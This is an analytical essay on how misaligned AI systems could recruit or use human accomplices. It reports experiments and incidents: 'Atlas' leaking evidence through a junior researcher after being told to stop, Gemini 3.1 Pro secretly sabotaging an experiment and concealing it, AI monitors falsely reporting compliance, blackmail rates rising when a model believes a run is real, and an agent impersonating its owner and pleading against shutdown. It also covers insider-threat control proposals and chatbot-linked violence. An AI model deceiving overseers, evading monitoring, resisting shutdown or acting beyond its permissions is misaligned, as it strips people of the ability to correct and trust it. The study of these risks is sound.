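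After the company released the model, the employee responsible resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared drive. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who had come to it with questions. It gave her evidence she wouldn't have found by herself, told her that outsiders were relying on the false result, and offered her every document it had if she decided to act. Jenny was afraid of losing her career, and Atlas repeatedly told her that she didn't have to do anything. In the end she asked Atlas to help her word a question to researchers at other companies, and she posted its draft.

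Jenny doesn't fit neatly into any of the five kinds of accomplice in the first section. Atlas didn't pay, threaten or deceive her, and she acted mainly because she thought it was right. An appeal to conscience like this might work on careful, honest employees who would report a bribe immediately. It would also be hard to train models not to make such appeals without making them worse at raising legitimate concerns. Atlas's concern was legitimate, and Lynch and colleagues object only to what it did after the leadership had told it to stop.

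This is one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was striking. Another AI played Jenny, so the exchange isn't evidence that a real employee would have agreed. The researchers couldn't reliably count how often models coached somebody like this, but they found that models leaked confidential information themselves in nine of 260 runs across 13 models. Earlier in the scenario, Atlas's colleagues had also praised it for raising concerns, which taught it that doing so gets results.

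Models differ a lot in whether they act openly, and an AI that tells people when it disobeys them would be bad at conspiring. In another of these simulations, models objected on ethical grounds to an experiment they had to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of those. Most other models interfered at least occasionally but nearly always told the team.

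### Shops, a party and a mug business

An AI willing to cause harm through people is unlikely to succeed if it can't manage them. The trials with real people have mostly involved cheerful, harmless projects, so participants had no reason to report anything. The trials still required some of the skills an AI would need to run a group of paid helpers, such as finding people, giving them instructions and keeping track of what they did.

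In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and set prices, while Andon's staff restocked the shelves. Customers talked it into discounts and free gifts, and it lost money. Supercar Blondie's *American startup lets its AI assistant run its shop* recounts that Claude also claimed to have made a deal at the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons* and promised to meet colleagues in person. By the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues were describing the shop as profitable.

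Andon Labs went further in 2026 by leasing a shop in San Francisco and putting an AI called Luna in charge. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time employees. It told some applicants that it was an AI only when they asked. Andon Labs formally employed the staff and guaranteed their wages, so they didn't have to trust Luna to pay them. A criminal recruit would have no such protection, so the same offer would be much less attractive.

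AI Village, a project by the non-profit Sage, gives several agents their own computers and a shared goal while the public watches. In 2025 its agents raised about $2,000 for charity. They also organised an event in a San Francisco park, where a human volunteer hosted 23 people who came to hear a story the agents had written. The agents had wasted hours on a contact list that didn't exist. They later recruited 39 people for an experiment but forgot to include anything to compare. In another project, they wrote about 300 emails to charities and journalists. Most contained false statements, and most never arrived because the agents had made up the addresses.

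The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent more freedom and less support. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reports that they gave it an email account, social media, a payment card and about two weeks. The agent named itself Cassandra. When they asked it to report a pothole, it complained to the council and then wrote to Fry's member of parliament, signing the letter with Fry's name. It also ran up more than $100 in computing costs trying to buy 50 paperclips, but failed to get them.

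Cass then designed a mug and opened an online shop without being told how. Fry's team told it they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it sold a mug by nine the next morning. Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor, explaining that it was an AI about to lose its memory, and offered its mugs to the Science Museum. Nobody bought one. The threat made Cass try to use people, but it did so by asking for sympathy and was truthful about being an AI.

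| Trial | What the agents achieved | Where they failed | What humans did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, 2025 | Found suppliers and took orders | Lost money and invented meetings | Restocked the shelves |
| Luna's shop | Hired two employees | Didn't always say it was an AI | Signed the lease and employed the staff |
| AI Village gathering | Attracted 23 guests | Spent hours on an imaginary contact list | Hosted the event |
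| Cass | Opened an online shop | Sold nothing | Set the tasks and supplied the accounts |

Cass's most revealing failure came when Fry used a second phone to pose as an engineer called George. Her team had told Cass not to share anything sensitive with George. But when George claimed that Cass would lose its memory unless it disclosed everything, Cass gave him its passwords and posted them on a public website. Other agents have been fooled just as easily. In late 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded the AI running their newsroom's vending machine to give away most of the stock, partly by showing it a forged board document.

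Such gullibility would be dangerous for an AI with accomplices. A helper who wanted more money could invent an emergency, and a police officer could pose as a willing recruit and ask who else was involved. The leaking tests suggest the same weakness, since the models sent blueprints to a stranger without proof that the rival company existed. Better models will probably be harder to fool, but an AI that trusts nobody would struggle to work with people.

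### When the AI is the insider

An AI that already has access to an organisation's systems may not need to recruit anyone. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose that the US government treat AI models in sensitive jobs as potential insider threats. Their definition of an insider includes people who cause damage unintentionally, so an AI can fit it even if it's unclear whether the AI has intentions. American military personnel already use AI on classified networks, and the military's main AI platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. But most rules about insiders refer to people, so they may not cover AI.

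The proposal adapts measures that governments already use for staff. Agencies would test a model in the conditions where it will work, monitor it continuously, and set up controls that prevent serious harm even if the tests and monitoring miss something. They would also decide in advance what behaviour would lead them to withdraw a model's access. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that behaves badly in a laboratory won't necessarily do so at work.

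They also call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people, which seems too strong. An agency can test an AI thousands of times before giving it access and record everything it does afterwards, and it can't do either with an employee. But copies of the same AI are likely to share the same faults. Suppose each of 100 employees independently has a 1% chance of being disloyal. The chance that at least one is disloyal is 63%, and the chance that all of them are is practically zero. If 100 copies of one AI replace them, and the copies are either all loyal or all disloyal, both chances are 1%.

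In this example, the AI is safer than the employees if one traitor can cause a disaster, but far more dangerous if a disaster requires a hundred officials to cooperate. Replacing staff with a single model could therefore reduce the risk of sabotage but weaken the safeguard against takeover that Forethought describes.

Agencies will probably use AI for much of the monitoring, because people can't read everything that thousands of agents do. Lynch and colleagues tested whether AI judges would report honestly on another AI that had refused its operator's instructions for ethical reasons. When an honest report would lead developers to train this refusal away, Claude Opus 4.8 falsely reported in 74% of cases that the AI had complied. When the consequence was reversed, it did so in 3%. Stricter definitions and permission to abstain greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The researchers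 had chosen refusals that Claude was likely to approve of. Models from other companies were much more accurate, so a monitor from a different developer might be safer.

An AI insider also poses a different problem from an outside AI that recruits a human insider. The AI insider doesn't have to make an offer that somebody could report, but it can do only what its permissions allow, and it loses its access once somebody switches it off. An outside AI has to find a suitable employee and win them over, and it risks exposure in the process. If it succeeds, it gains a helper who can enter buildings and keeps their access even if the AI stops running.

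Atlas started as an insider, and when the company's controls blocked its messages, it turned to a human colleague who could still send them. Limiting what an AI can do directly may therefore make its relationships with staff more important. An organisation that monitors only which files and systems its AI uses would miss the most important part of what Atlas did, its conversation with that colleague.

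### Suspicion and stamina

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real work. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, it concluded that it was in a test 65% of the time and in a real deployment 21% of the time. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs it judged to be tests and 55.1% of those it judged to be real. A model's written reasoning may not match what drives its behaviour, so these results don't prove that suspecting a test made it behave better.

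Lynch and colleagues mention more direct evidence. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. Some of the improvement in recent models may therefore come from recognising a famous scenario, although 7% is still much lower than the rates in 2025. Suspecting a test also doesn't always improve behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment about equally often whether or not it had written that it might be in a test.

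The blackmail tests also end with a single email. To use Johnson as an accomplice, the AI would have had to deal with his reply, make sure he kept his promise, and stop him from telling anyone for as long as the threat lasted. Even Atlas's story is short compared with the two years Jia Tan spent on XZ Utils. The trials with real people lasted longer, but the agents had no secret to keep from the people they worked with.

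Small improvements in reliability make a large difference over a long campaign. An agent that handles 95% of its dealings with people correctly has an 8% chance of handling fifty in a row without a mistake, while one that handles 99% correctly has a 61% chance. Luna could recover from hiring the wrong person, but an AI hiding a plot might not recover from the same mistake.

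## Observations of deployed AI systems and the people who act for them

Anyone can now give an AI agent a budget and let it hire strangers, and many people confide in chatbots as they once would have only in a friend. Some people have therefore acted for an AI, or at least because of one. Some did it for money, some had lost touch with reality, and others were devoted to a particular model. Their behaviour is evidence of how an AI could get human help, but much weaker evidence that an AI would seek it, because a chatbot that affirms its user's beliefs may have no aim of its own.

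### Hiring through RentAHuman

RentAHuman opened to the public in early February 2026. People list their skills and hourly rates, and an AI agent or a person can post a task, choose among the applicants and release payment after seeing proof of the work. Mehta and Deshkumar (*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, 2026) downloaded all 303 tasks that were public on 20 February. Some tasks were open to hundreds of workers, so the 303 tasks had 12,049 places in total.

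Software had posted 99 of the tasks (32.7%) through programmatic channels, without anyone filling in a web form. That software could be an autonomous agent or a short script that a person wrote. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another asked for results to be sent to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make. Both are good evidence of automation, but neither shows who chose the tasks. The workers knew even less, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used software.

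A few tasks look as if an agent posted them without being told to. An account named after the coding assistant Cursor posted seven software and design jobs, possibly without the knowledge of the developer using Cursor. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body," though the account's owner could easily have told the agent to write that.

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abusive tasks into six classes.

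| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as somebody else |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Taking a photograph that records its location |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following a page |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time codes |
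| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through someone's link |

The $25 per worker reported as the median price of abuse is the median for all tasks, and most of the abusive tasks cost less. The number of abusive tasks is also unclear. The six classes add up to 35, but a later test includes 51, so somewhere between one in nine and one in six tasks were abusive.

The researchers applied some of the labels too loosely. Seven of the twelve tasks they labelled as reconnaissance were to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours, and they also labelled the task involving a cold Pepsi in Barcelona as relevant to security. Other tasks were clearly suspicious. One was to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact in person. Another was for a native English speaker to attend interviews and daily meetings under someone else's professional profile, which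 would suit the North Korean programmers who pose as Americans.

Willing workers were easy to find. A request for new email accounts drew 87 applications, and the one for help with login codes drew 79. But few applicants seem to have got any work. Mehta and Deshkumar give two figures for the share of places that requesters filled, 0.8% and about 2.4%. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no worker on record. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a task and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

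Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* describes how the Wired reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for AI agents for $20 an hour and then for $5, and heard from nobody. One agent did accept him for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic, but the job turned out to be a publicity stunt for a start-up. When he ignored the agent's next message, it sent ten more by the following day, sometimes only half an hour apart, and then started writing to his work email address. The nagging put him off, and a nervous criminal recruit would probably have reacted at least as badly.

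RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* page now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, up from 539,000 in February 2026. It doesn't show how many tasks have been finished, and people can create a profile without ever working. In February, the site clearly had enough workers but lacked employers who could finish what they started. AI agents have improved a good deal since then, so a new study might find much more completed work.

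Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple filtering rules, based on features such as requests to make contact outside the site. The rules flagged 52 tasks, only one of them innocent. But the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new tasks, and anyone who knew them could reword a request to avoid being flagged.

### Crimes made of innocent errands

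A filter that reads task descriptions cannot detect when a harmless errand serves a crime. Krook argues that criminal law would also be hard to apply to such errands. In one example, a user wants to rob a bank, and an AI agent hires people to rent a van, drive it somewhere and teach the user to pick locks. Each job can be legal by itself, and none of the workers needs to know about the robbery.

When someone uses an ignorant helper to commit a crime, English law usually holds that person responsible instead of the helper. In an old case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, because she was his innocent agent. This rule doesn't work if an AI planned the crime. The law treats an AI as property, which can't have a guilty mind, so there may be nobody to convict in the helper's place.

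Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent hires people to set up a company and organise meetings, and the business turns out to be a pyramid scheme. The scheme has victims, but everyone involved has a defence, because the user never intended a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the workers may have thought the company was genuine.

Krook considers whether each of four parties is liable in five scenarios, and in 9 of the 20 outcomes the party isn't. Five of those 9 are for the AI itself, which isn't liable in any scenario, so the other three parties escape liability in only 4 of 15 outcomes. A user who intends a crime is still guilty if they split it into errands, so splitting it protects them only if the police can't trace them. Workers who suspect something and decide not to ask may also be guilty through wilful ignorance. The gap in liability is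 widest when an agent goes beyond its instructions and hires people who suspect nothing, which is also the case closest to a misaligned AI with accomplices.

In August 2026, an American appeals court ruled that when an AI agent gets into a computer system, the federal hacking law treats a person as the one doing the "accessing", as Mike Masnick explains on Techdirt's *negligence* page. Masnick thinks the difficult part is working out which person that is.

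Krook would hold users and workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove intent, and developers strictly liable for some harm to the public. Strict liability would give people a reason to ask what an odd job is for, but it would also punish some who had no way of finding out. Krook doubts that punishing the AI would achieve anything, since its user could open a new chat.

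Innocent errands are not enough for some crimes, however. In the bank example, the user still has to commit the robbery. An AI without a criminal user would need even the last step to look harmless, which would rule out a crime like the warehouse fire in London.

Krook also mentions a real case of an agent pressuring someone. In February 2026, an AI agent wrote and published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer thought the agent was trying to shame them into accepting it. The case resembles Anthropic's blackmail tests, and the agent seemed to be pursuing a goal, though a petty one that probably came from its user's instructions. The pressure failed because the programmer publicised the attack instead of giving in.

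### A mission near Miami airport

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and killed himself that October. His father sued Google in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) and the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* describe the family's allegations in detail.

The family alleges that Gemini adopted a persona Gavalas hadn't asked for, called him its husband and convinced him that it was conscious. It told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father worked for a foreign intelligence service. On 29 September, it sent him to a storage centre near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, which was to become its body. It told him to cause a "catastrophic accident" and leave no evidence or witnesses. He went with knives, but no truck arrived.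 Two days later he went back to look for a medical mannequin but couldn't get in. The family says Gemini then presented death as a way for the two of them to be together.

Google disputes this account in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, saying that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. A Google representative told the Miami Herald that the conversation was fantasy role-play. The family says Gavalas asked Gemini whether it was role-play and Gemini told him it wasn't. Both sides could be right about what Gemini wrote, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one message and return to its character in the next.

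Much less has been independently confirmed. Public records confirm that Gavalas was facing a domestic violence charge and that he and his wife had stopped paying their mortgage. The family's lawyer says he had no history of mental illness. The companies and places in the story are real, but the complaint quotes only parts of the conversations, so outsiders can't tell who first brought up the robot or the weapons. The family says Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks. Their lawyer doesn't know whether anyone at Google saw the most alarming messages, according to *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026).

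No court has tested these allegations. On 15 May 2026, Google asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing partly that a chatbot's outputs aren't a suitable subject for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Google also invokes the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The family replied that "Gemini's outputs are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). The latest reported step is Google's reply, which MLex covered in July in *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). A dismissal wouldn't show that the family's story is false, because a judge deciding such a motion generally assumes that the alleged facts are true.

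Even if everything the family alleges is true, Gemini probably wasn't pursuing a goal. The truck and the robot seem to have been imaginary, so Gemini had nothing to gain from the mission. It then allegedly encouraged the death of the only person helping it. Gemini may have been continuing a familiar science fiction plot, in which a lonely machine needs rescuing from its captors, because its user kept responding.

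Gavalas's alleged behaviour is more worrying than Gemini's. He apparently drove ninety minutes with knives to commit a violent crime, and he knew he was dealing with an AI. No experiment could ethically test whether someone would do this. Grace expects people to be wary of helping an AI because they can't be sure of its values, but Gavalas seems to have helped because he believed it was conscious and loved him.

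### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

The evidence is much firmer in the British case of Jaswant Singh Chail. Chail was 19 when he broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty, and the prosecution presented his messages in court. In October 2023, after hearing from several psychiatrists, a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital.

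Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created in the app Replika. On 5 December, less than three weeks before the break-in, he first told Sarai that he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed." But he had already tried to join the army and the Ministry of Defence Police to get closer to the royal family, and he wanted revenge for the British massacre of Indians at Amritsar in 1919. The judge found that he had thought about killing before he became psychotic.

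Sarai could hold a conversation but couldn't plan anything, so encouraging a would-be killer evidently takes very little capability. Krook thinks that a human who wrote the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. In one English case, a husband replied "oh goody" to a man who said he would kill the husband's wife, and the court considered that enough encouragement. But an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime, and nothing suggests that Sarai intended anything when it agreed with Chail about the assassination. It might have agreed with him about other subjects in much the same way.

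The family's account of the Gavalas case goes further, alleging that Gemini supplied the enemies, the address and the time. If the account is true, Gemini provided a plan, whereas the chatbot in the case four years earlier approved of the user's own. Two cases can't establish a trend, and the allegations in the more alarming one haven't been proved.

Both men apparently expected to be with their AI companions after death. Such a belief would make a person very hard to deter, since neither prison nor being shot by police is much of a threat to someone who wants to die. It would also make them a poor accomplice for anything complicated. Chail told the first officer who stopped him that he had come to kill the Queen, and Gavalas allegedly left when he couldn't get into a storage room.

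### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

Devotion to an AI usually takes a much milder form. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Large numbers of users complained, many under the slogan "keep4o". Some had built their work around the old model, and others described losing a friend or partner. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and it returned within a week. Altman admitted that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake.

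Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign and found both practical dependence on GPT-4o and emotional attachment to it. Lai also concluded that taking away users' choice turned private disappointment into a protest about their rights. Some of the appeals read as if GPT-4o had written them, but users would still have had to ask for the text and post it.

GPT-4o could win these defenders without a plan, because OpenAI trained it partly on users' ratings, and people tend to give good ratings to a model that is warm and agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering, and it blamed this partly on giving too much weight to users' approval. If a model is trained to please people, some of them will not want to lose it, whatever the model is like otherwise.

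The campaign to keep GPT-4o is a small real example of the scenario in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, in which ordinary people legally defend an AI because they like it. The campaign succeeded quickly, but only because OpenAI could satisfy it cheaply by giving paying users one more option. Although the campaign delayed the model's retirement by six months, OpenAI remained in control throughout and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite renewed protests. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day.

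A safety problem with GPT-4o might have been harder to fix if half of all users had felt that strongly about keeping it. But signing a petition is much less extreme than harming somebody for a chatbot, and there is no sign that more than a handful of its admirers would have considered doing that.

### Personas that spread

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a LessWrong post by Adele Lopez from September 2025, describes people who became devoted to their chatbots. That spring, many people, most of them using GPT-4o, began to report that their chatbot had awakened. The chatbots took on mystical personas with a shared vocabulary of spirals and recursion. Their users started websites and online communities, argued for AI rights, and published prompts that would bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Some posted coded or symbolic messages for other AIs to read.

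Lopez found that people who used a lot of psychedelics or cannabis, had a mental illness or brain injury, or were interested in mysticism seemed especially likely to become involved. Lopez looked for them among people who posted such material, so their histories can't show how many users met a similar persona and dismissed it. Psychedelics and mysticism might also just make people more willing to write publicly about the experience.

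A persona, like a biological parasite, can spread without wanting anything. Suppose chatbots produce thousands of slightly different personas, and a few happen to encourage users to tell other people about them. Those few will become more common.

How far a persona spreads depends on how many new followers each follower brings in on average. If the average is 0.9, each original follower leads to only about ten followers in total, including the original, before the persona dies out. If it stays at 1.1, the fiftieth round of recruitment will be more than a hundred times as large as the first. Nobody has measured this average. The personas clearly didn't take over the internet, and retiring GPT-4o probably made it harder for them to spread, although some followers moved them to other models.

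An AI with a real aim could use the same method deliberately. Its helpers would copy its messages without pay, and most would think they were helping a friend. So far, though, the followers have mainly produced a lot of strange text, and Lopez doesn't describe an organised project to hurt people or gain power.

Surveys suggest that attachment to AI is common, but they define it broadly. In 2025, the American non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. About a third found such conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends, but four-fifths of the users spent more time with real friends. Usage records give a much smaller number. In an OpenAI study of ChatGPT use from the same year, about 2% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. These figures don't measure how many people would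 do something for an AI if it asked.

### A few cases among a billion users

More than a billion people use AI, and there are few known cases of someone attempting serious violence at a chatbot's urging. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Among a billion users, that would be 700,000 and 1.5 million people. Many of them would have been unwell anyway. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a billion users would include roughly three million people with schizophrenia even if chatbots had no effect on mental health.

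Lawsuits are a poor way to find out how often chatbots cause harm. Lawyers choose the most damaging excerpts, and some advertise for clients. Wisner Baum's *Gemini Lawsuit Against Google for Mental Health Harm & Suicide* invites people who became unwell after using Gemini to contact the firm, which charges nothing unless it wins. Many cases also end before anyone has established the facts. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in principle to settle five lawsuits without admitting liability. Reporters also choose the most dramatic lawsuits, so a reader could easily think such events happen every week.

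Some cases must also go unnoticed. People learned about the trips to the airport because Gavalas died and his family read the conversations. If he had recovered, he would probably have told nobody. A person who carries out a small illegal task for a chatbot has even less reason to mention it.

Suppose that one in 100 million chatbot users would go out armed because a chatbot asked, which would be ten people among a billion users. That is nearly as many as the inner circle of Aum Shinrikyo, but these people would be scattered around the world, many of them would be seriously ill, and they would lack the years together that made Aum's leaders obey Asahara. If one person in 10,000 has the kind of access that could cause a catastrophe, there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of the ten has it. If a hundred times as many people are willing and most have never come to light, the chance rises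 to about 10%. These rates are invented, but they show how much the risk depends on the number of willing people who remain unknown.

Such accomplices should be easier to stop when the chatbot runs on a company's servers, because the company can read every message, but this helps only if somebody acts on what they read. O'Brien reports that OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered telling the Canadian police about its owner, Jesse Van Rootselaar. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and killed eight people in British Columbia the following February. It isn't clear from O'Brien's report what ChatGPT contributed, if anything. If an AI secretly rented a server and recruited people from there, no company would be reading its messages.
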